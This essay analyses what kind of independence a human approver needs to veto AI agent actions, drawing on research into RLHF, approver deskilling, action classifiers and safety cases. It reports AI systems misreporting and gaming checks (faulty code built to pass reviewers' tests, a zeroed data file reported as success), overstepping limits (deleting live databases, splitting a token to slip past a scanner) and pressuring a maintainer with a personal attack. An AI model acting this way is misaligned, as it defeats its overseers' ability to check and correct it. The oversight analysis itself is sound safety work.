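An AI can become more misleading even if nobody instructs it to argue for a wrong answer. Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are likely to rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares models before and after this training. In one task, 35 reviewers had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long text. In the other, 10 programming students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

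Training raised the reviewers' approval rate by 6 to 9 percentage points on the questions and by 14 points on the programs, but hardly improved correctness. To isolate the effect on misses, Wen and colleagues looked at the problems the model got wrong both before and after training. In one version of the question task, reviewers accepted 41 per cent of these wrong answers before training and 65 per cent after. The acceptance rate for wrong programs rose by 18 points.

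On the programming task, reviewers typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues imitated them by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests. The trained model learned to write faulty programs that passed every test the reviewers devised. On the question task, it learned to select or invent supporting evidence. In effect, training shifted the model's mistakes toward ones the reviewers would miss, although the model had never studied an individual reviewer and nobody had asked it to deceive.

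The models were small and dated from 2023, and reviewers with more time might have caught more. Later research has mostly extended the finding to other kinds of behaviour rather than repeating the experiment on stronger models. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites work showing that people prefer and trust models that agree with them too readily. It also cites tests in which agents hid their failure at a task, for instance by fabricating files. The agent in the July 2026 incident went further and invented people to endorse its work.

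The evidence suggests that an approver who has only the AI's account and limited time is not robust. A persuader with an assigned answer and a model trained on approval both made people more likely to accept false claims. These studies provide much weaker evidence about an approver who can look up a decisive fact, because the quiz takers were not allowed to look facts up and Wen and colleagues' reviewers had only minutes.

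### Whether oversight erodes the skills it needs

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that approvers also get worse over time, saying that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that as a machine takes over an industrial task, its operators practise less and lose track of what is going on, so they are least prepared when the machine fails and they have to step in.

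With AI agents, Mitchell and her co-authors expect a feedback loop. A tired or out-of-practice approver accepts any fluent explanation. If the developer trains the agent on these approvals as signs of success, the agent learns to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which encourage even less scrutiny. Wen and colleagues' experiment supports the part of the loop about training. The evidence that approvers' abilities decline comes partly from users' own reports and early measurements of brain activity in people writing essays with AI.

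Communications of the ACM cites more direct evidence from medicine, a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of endoscopists who routinely used AI. When they worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so other changes may have contributed.

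One of three objections that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi answer is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Their reply gives reason to expect slower adaptation but does not rule it out.

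Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. The three agree in part, but point out that an explanation's usefulness is limited by the reader's ability to judge it, and that no screen design can prevent exhaustion. Hossain and colleagues' results support the objection, since better evidence more than halved the miss rate. But their sessions lasted about 20 minutes, too short to show what happens after months of approvals.

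The last objection is that well-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and her co-authors reply that developers do not yet have such AI, and that training on people's preferences cannot replace oversight if those preferences come from people who have stopped checking.

The marketing professor Shiri Melumad replies more mildly that passive use of AI is harmful but AI itself is not, according to Wharton Human-AI Research's *Are We Being Deskilled by AI?* (2026). Her view is compatible with Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's position, since their remedies include regular practice without AI. But it does little to ease concerns about vetoes, because clicking "approve" is one of the most passive ways to work with an AI.

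### Attention and independence

An inattentive approver and a dependent one leave the same record, a harmful request marked "approved". The 1,053 testers of Claude Code mostly approved commands whose danger was visible on the screen. They failed largely through inattention, and a second source of evidence would have done little to help people who did not read the first. By contrast, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers who saw only a short description could not have known, however alert they were, that report.csv contained raw invoices.

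A company can distinguish poor attention or skill from dependence on the agent by using the experiment described earlier, in which only one of two groups of approvers sees the agent's account. For this purpose, the company plants dangerous requests and gives both groups enough other evidence to judge them. If both groups miss the requests at the same high rate, the likely problem is attention or skill. If only the group that reads the account misses them, the likely problem is dependence on the agent.

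Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend that tired approvers get breaks, rotation between tasks and fewer requests, and that approvers who are losing their skills practice unaided. None of these measures gives approvers information that the agent did not supply. The company has to provide that information through records the agent does not control, or at least have approvers examine the action before they read the agent's reasons.

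An approver may also notice the danger and still let the action through. Gaube and colleagues distinguish failing to detect a problem from failing to intervene, and warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. More rest or better records would not help an engineer whose bonus depends on finishing the clean-up by Friday. For such cases, Mitchell and her co-authors suggest giving the veto to somebody who does not benefit from the approval.

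Some remedies work against each other. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the full log reduced misses but raised the median decision time from 16 to 39 seconds and made the work feel considerably more demanding. At those speeds, an engineer with 200 requests a day would spend more than two hours reviewing instead of less than one. Under such pressure, people may rely more on the AI's suggestion, as the pathologists seem to have done, so a company that adds evidence without cutting the number of requests could lose some of the independence the evidence was meant to add.

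## Which kind of independence a human veto needs

A company has limited reviewing time, so it has to decide which kind of independence to prioritize. The case for putting robustness first is that people want a veto partly in case the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developer and user did not intend, or compromised, meaning that it acts for an attacker. Such an AI would try to get its harmful actions approved. If it usually succeeds, the veto fails in one of the cases it exists for, even if it catches every honest mistake. A veto therefore needs a low worst-case miss rate.

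This argument fits some vetoes much better than others, and people who favour another notion of independence can question it at several points.

### What people rely on a veto for

When Anthropic designed the classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code, it listed four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous:

- Overeagerness: the agent understands what the user wants but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by using a password it happened to find.
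- Honest mistakes: the agent misjudges what its action will affect, perhaps because it takes a shared resource for a test copy.
- Prompt injection: an attacker has planted instructions in a file or web page, and the agent follows them.
- Misalignment: the agent pursues a goal of its own.

Anthropic tuned the classifier to overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had examples of both from its own testing. It says the defence is the same in all four cases, which is to block the action. That is true, but the classifier's miss rate may vary widely by cause. An overeager agent and an attacker may try to run the same command, but only the attacker will search for a version that gets through. Since attackers use prompt injection, a veto may have to cope with actions chosen to win approval even if every model is perfectly aligned.

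The risk from misalignment itself is harder to judge. Anthropic had not seen this risk in practice when it drew up the list. SiliconANGLE reports that in August 2026 the company raised its estimate of the risk that a model would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, from "very low" to "low", because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

A designer can also decline to promise any protection against misalignment. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for OpenAI's current coding agent. The agent works inside a restricted area, the sandbox, and a second agent approves or refuses any action that reaches outside it. On synthetic test cases, this reviewer stopped 90.3 per cent of overeager actions. But Trębacz and colleagues warn users not to treat it as protection against scheming, in which a model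 hides its intentions. A scheming model could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer can't see it. The argument for robustness doesn't apply here, because nobody relies on the check to stop scheming.

Google DeepMind relied on human oversight in its 2025 safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind concluded that the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. In one step, it assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. It inferred that an AI under similar oversight would have to be as good at concealment as the most skilled people to cause such harm.

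*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found this argument's reliance on oversight unjustified. DeepMind gives no worked examples to support the assumption and doesn't specify who reviews the AI's actions, with what authority, or how quickly they could intervene. The assumption also has historical counterexamples. In 2012, ordinary controls at the trading firm Knight Capital let through a single faulty code change without anyone having to conceal it. The code sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over 460 million dollars.

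Barrett and colleagues add that AIs work faster than people, produce more than anyone can read, and run in many copies that share the same faults. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35 to 56 per cent of the time. DeepMind listed several of these weaknesses itself. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or published it only as research. A developer who counts on human approval to contain a misaligned AI needs evidence about the worst-case miss rate, which a good record of catching ordinary errors does not provide.

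### Whether such an AI would seek approval

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that almost any goal gives an AI some reason to make refusals less likely. Suppose an agent gets 100 points for completing a plan, and an engineer refuses such plans 30 per cent of the time. Cutting refusals to 10 per cent would gain the agent 20 points on average, whether the plan is to free disk space or to cure a disease. Benevolent goals do not remove this reason, because an agent that gives equal weight to the welfare of a million people would count the harm of manipulating the one engineer who can stop it as very small.

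Clark's argument applies only to an agent that regards its goal as settled and sees nothing to learn from a refusal. An agent that is unsure may prefer to ask. Suppose it thinks a deletion has an 80 per cent chance of gaining 10 points and a 20 per cent chance of losing 20. Going ahead without asking is worth 8 − 4 = 4 points on average. Asking an engineer who always decides correctly is worth 8, because the engineer prevents the loss. Asking an engineer who tosses a coin is worth only 2. So even an uncertain agent has a reason to defer only if the engineer is competent, which gives companies another reason to keep their approvers in practice.

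Clark concedes that the argument shows that an incentive exists, but not how strongly an AI would act on it. People also disagree about how many real systems treat their goals as settled.

However, an AI can work around a check without having a hidden goal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods. While trying to solve a problem, the model found that other systems had successful private solutions and tried to get them. A scanner blocked the attempt because the command contained an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the whole token was never visible to the scanner. OpenAI concludes that such a model can learn the blind spots of an approval system. It paused internal access to the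 model until it had better safeguards.

Other models have avoided asking. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) placed twelve models in a simulated AI laboratory where the project lead had decided to run an experiment despite the model's objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid this from the team in 11 of them. In one run it reasoned that cancelling the job would alert people, so it replaced a data file with zeros, let the experiment finish and reported success. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked detailed questions. Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention once. The other ten models all interfered openly at times, but none hid an intervention in 200 runs.

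Lynch and colleagues were searching for scenarios that would produce such failures, so these rates don't indicate how often the failures would occur in ordinary use. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. Even so, its method shows that no kind of independence in the approver will help if a system can run something different from what the approver saw. The training program loaded whatever file it found in a certain folder, without checking that it matched the version the team had approved. The premise that a misaligned AI would seek approval is therefore most plausible where the AI cannot bypass the approver.

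### How rare a misleading AI has to be

Someone who thinks uncorrelated errors are enough can accept all of this and reply that agents make honest mistakes every day but rarely deceive deliberately. Whether this reply succeeds depends on the expected harm from each.

Suppose an AI proposes something harmful by accident in 2 per cent of decisions, and the approver misses 5 per cent of these proposals. Accidental harm then gets through in 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 of decisions, or 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that the AI tries to mislead the approver in a share q of decisions, and knows the approver's blind spot so well that it always succeeds. If each deliberate harm is k times as bad as an average accident, the two contribute equally to expected harm when

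q × k = 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001.

If deliberate harms are no worse than accidents, the AI has to mislead in 1 decision in 1,000 to do as much damage as accidents do. If they are 100 times worse, 1 decision in 100,000 is enough. An AI with imperfect knowledge, like the one in the earlier example whose picks got through 30 per cent of the time, would have to try about three times as often.

The result depends heavily on how well the approver catches accidents. The last two rows of the following table use the miss rates that Anthropic measured for its classifier and for the 1,053 testers:

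| Share of accidental harms missed | Break-even frequency, harms equally bad | Break-even frequency, deliberate harms 100 times worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 11% (classifier) | 1 in 450 | 1 in 45,000 |
| 86.4% (testers) | 1 in 58 | 1 in 5,800 |

A company whose approvers perform like the testers should probably deal with accidents first, because its approvers will miss almost all of them. As approvers get better at catching accidents, a misleading AI causes a larger share of the remaining harm.

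SecurityBrief New Zealand provides some evidence about how often deception occurs. It reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. No run triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

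This supports the reply more strongly than one might expect. If the monitor could catch every case, finding none in 10 million runs would give 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 3 million. If it caught only 3 per cent of cases, the same result would still put the rate below 1 in 100,000, which is the break-even point when the harms are 100 times worse than accidents (counting each run as one decision).

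But the calculation assumes that the monitor catches a fixed share of schemers, and a capable schemer might avoid it every time. The runs are also not independent trials, because thousands of them use copies of the same model. A new model with a fault could therefore raise the rate everywhere at once. Counting only schemers also leaves out prompt injection and models that evade a check just to finish a task.

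*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) offers a different reason to expect accidents. It separates two kinds of error by having models repeat the same task. An error is systematic if the model goes wrong in the same way every time, as one would expect from a model with a wrong goal, and incoherent if it goes wrong differently each time. Across all the tasks and models in the study, failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting. In several settings, larger models were also more incoherent than smaller ones.

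If this continues, the failures of long-running agents will look more like accidents than plots. But the measure is the share of error that is incoherent, and a small systematic share could still cause most of the damage. An AI may also fail differently from run to run but still deceive people consistently within a single run. In the July 2026 incident, the agent kept up its invented identities within one run.

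The size of k matters as much as the frequency. Deliberate harms could easily be 100 times worse than the average accident, because a misleading AI can choose the most damaging action available to it. They need not be 100 times worse than the worst accident, since accidents can be enormous, as Knight Capital's was. Uncorrelated errors are enough if an agent can at most spoil an afternoon's work. But if it could delete a company's last backup, accepting the reply requires more confidence about rare events than anyone has.

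### Separation as a practical target

The case for aiming at causal separation is that people can inspect it. An administrator can look up who can edit a log and which text reaches a reviewer, whereas nobody can observe a worst-case miss rate. Separation also helps against honest mistakes, since an approver who has not read the agent's reasons cannot be misled by errors in them. And a company can set it up without guessing at the AI's motives.

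Trębacz and colleagues give a related reason for making the reviewer a separate agent. Training rewards the main agent for completing the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval requirement as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should go ahead. This separates the agents' roles more than their evidence.

The scanner that looked for authentication tokens shows how little separation can achieve on its own. It was designed to check only the command and ignore the model's messages, so the model could influence it only through the action. The model got past it by changing the action. The model had openly described this workaround in its messages to the user, so anyone who read them would have discovered the problem that the scanner missed.

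Anthropic accepts this limitation in its own classifier, which also ignores the agent's words. It regards separate monitoring of a model's written reasoning as a complement, because the reasoning can reveal the intention behind a harmless-looking action. A human approver could combine the two by deciding before reading the agent's account, as described earlier, and then letting the account change an approval to a refusal but never the reverse. An admission or contradiction in the account could then still stop the action, but the rule doesn't help with actions in the approver's blind spot.

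Separation can also disappear without anyone deciding to give it up. Barrett and colleagues note that AI systems may help write the monitors, tests and logging software that people later use to oversee them. An administrator who confirms that an agent cannot edit a log would also have to ask who wrote the logging program.

OpenAI added a monitor to close the gap its scanner left. The monitor follows the whole sequence of a model's actions and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and the ones they missed were minor. A person approving single commands has the same weakness as the scanner, because several steps can each look acceptable even when their combined result does not.

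### Setting specifications and halting the system

Some people think that robustness is simply out of reach for a human approver. A person cannot reliably judge the work of an AI that knows more, argues better and never gets tired. DeepMind itself acknowledges, according to Barrett and colleagues, that an AI with superhuman programming skill might get harmful code past reviewers without much stealth, because they would not understand it. If so, people should stop approving individual actions and concentrate on what no automated check can do for them. Ghanem identifies three such functions:

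- Authority over the specification. No automated check can reveal a wrong specification, as mentioned earlier, so the people the system serves have to decide what they really want.
- Accountability. Under current rules, a named person or organisation answers for an AI system's risks. Ghanem grants that a legislature could choose otherwise.
- A last-resort halt. An attacker who has corrupted a model may have corrupted every check that runs on it, so somebody outside needs the power to stop the whole system.

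None of these requires a person to approve individual actions. Instead, an accountable person defines in advance a class of actions the AI may take by itself and sets limits on their effects, and others audit a sample afterwards. Ghanem calls this an "action envelope" and restricts it to actions that people can reverse within a tolerable time. Ghanem predicts that, at high volume, such audits would catch more harmful actions than individual approvals do, but nobody has tested this directly.

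People may also pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents, but only 3 per cent of its requests to take a particular action. This suggests that people engage more with plans than with individual permission requests. It does not show that they would notice a dangerous plan, since they may reject plans merely because they dislike them.

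This is a good reason to have fewer vetoes, but not to abolish them. A halt comes too late for an action that takes seconds and cannot be undone, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database and backups. The person with the power to halt also has to know when to use it. If that person learns about the system only from reports the AI wrote, their decision may not be independent of the AI. Ghanem keeps individual approval for actions that are irreversible or have serious consequences, when there is time for a proper review. Anthropic also still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, despite its testers' poor results.

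A human veto can still be robust in some cases. A person who refuses everything has a worst-case miss rate of zero, however clever the AI is, and machine-checked proofs let people accept some claims from an AI far more capable than they are. But when nobody can verify the AI's claims, a person cannot expect both a low worst-case miss rate and few false blocks.

### What is special about a veto

A veto can only stop actions, so it cannot produce a better plan or restore deleted files. It also gives no protection against an AI that does harm by leaving work undone or doing it badly, because such an AI never has to ask for approval.

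An approver who is unsure can do nothing, an option that a juror or a forecaster lacks. If the approval software treats silence, an expired deadline or an unclear answer as a refusal, a misleading AI gains nothing by merely confusing the approver, because it needs a definite yes. This protection is lost if the software goes ahead when nobody responds, or if approvers habitually click "approve" to clear the queue.

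An approver can also become stricter, as in the prosecutor example, but it then makes more false blocks. Anthropic's classifier, for example, has a quick, cautious filter and a slower stage that reconsiders whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6 per cent of real overeager actions and blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary ones. With the slower stage added, the classifier missed 17 per cent and blocked 0.4 per cent, the rates mentioned earlier.

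In the engineer's year of 980 harmless requests and 20 harmful ones, the filter alone would produce about 83 false blocks and 1.3 misses, and the full system about 4 false blocks and 3.4 misses. The filter alone would therefore make about 38 more false blocks for each additional harmful action it stopped. That is worthwhile if the action would have destroyed the last backup, but not if it would have overwritten a temporary file. A false block does less harm when the agent can find another way to do the job, as OpenAI's coding agent does after more than half of the refusals it receives.

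Refusing by default is safe only when delay does no serious harm. Suppose the disk that holds the customer records is failing, and the agent asks to copy them elsewhere. An attacker who wants the records destroyed could plant a false warning that the destination is infected. If the engineer refuses because of the warning, the attacker succeeds without obtaining an approval. An attacker could use the same method to block an urgent security fix, or a request to disconnect a machine that is leaking data. Where delay can cause serious harm, the company therefore needs to know the worst-case rates of both false blocks and misses. For such emergencies, Ghanem proposes authorising reversible measures in advance, so that nobody has to approve them under pressure.

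An approver can also come under pressure for refusing a request. Lynch and colleagues describe a real incident in which a volunteer who maintained matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected an AI agent's code. The agent published a personal attack on the volunteer to get the decision reversed. An approver who can't be fooled may still give in to such pressure. A company can reduce it by hiding reviewers' identities from the agent and by requiring a second person's consent before anyone reverses a refusal.

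### Matching the notion to the case

Ghanem's framework sets a maximum level of autonomy for each kind of action based on its consequences, reversibility, verifiability and exposure to attackers, and on the time available. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important because it keeps an error from doing permanent damage. In 2025, an agent deleted a company's live database although the user had declared a freeze on all changes. The company recovered its data from a stored snapshot.

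The table below shows which notion of independence a veto needs, using a similar approach. An action counts as reversible only if the AI cannot interfere with the means of reversing it. Deleting PocketOS's database would not count, because the agent could delete the backups too. A claim counts as checkable if the approver can verify it in the time available without trusting the AI. The table is for cases where a miss would cause serious harm and waiting would cause none.

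Deleting the last backup is irreversible, but the engineer can check the claim that a second copy exists by trying to restore the database from it. If the company thinks the agent might mislead, the veto should be robust, and a full restoration on a machine the agent cannot reach would make it so. The engineer cannot run a similar check on the claim that the company will never need the records again. If the deletion depends on that claim, the engineer should refuse it, or first move the folder to storage the agent cannot touch, which makes the deletion reversible.

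| Threat | Reversible? | Checkable? | What the veto needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistakes | Yes | Yes or no | Uncorrelated errors, which an automated check and later audits may provide without a human veto |
| Honest mistakes | No | Yes | Uncorrelated errors, and enough causal separation that the approver does not take the decisive fact from the AI |
| Honest mistakes | No | No | Uncorrelated errors and a low miss rate, with refusal in case of doubt |
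| Misleading source | Yes | Yes | Causal separation, so that the approver or a later auditor can discover the deception and reverse the action |
| Misleading source | Yes | No | Causal separation, and a limit on how much the AI can do before someone examines the results |
| Misleading source | No | Yes | Robustness, through a test with a known worst-case miss rate |
| Misleading source | No | No | Robustness, which requires refusal unless someone can make the action reversible or the claim checkable |
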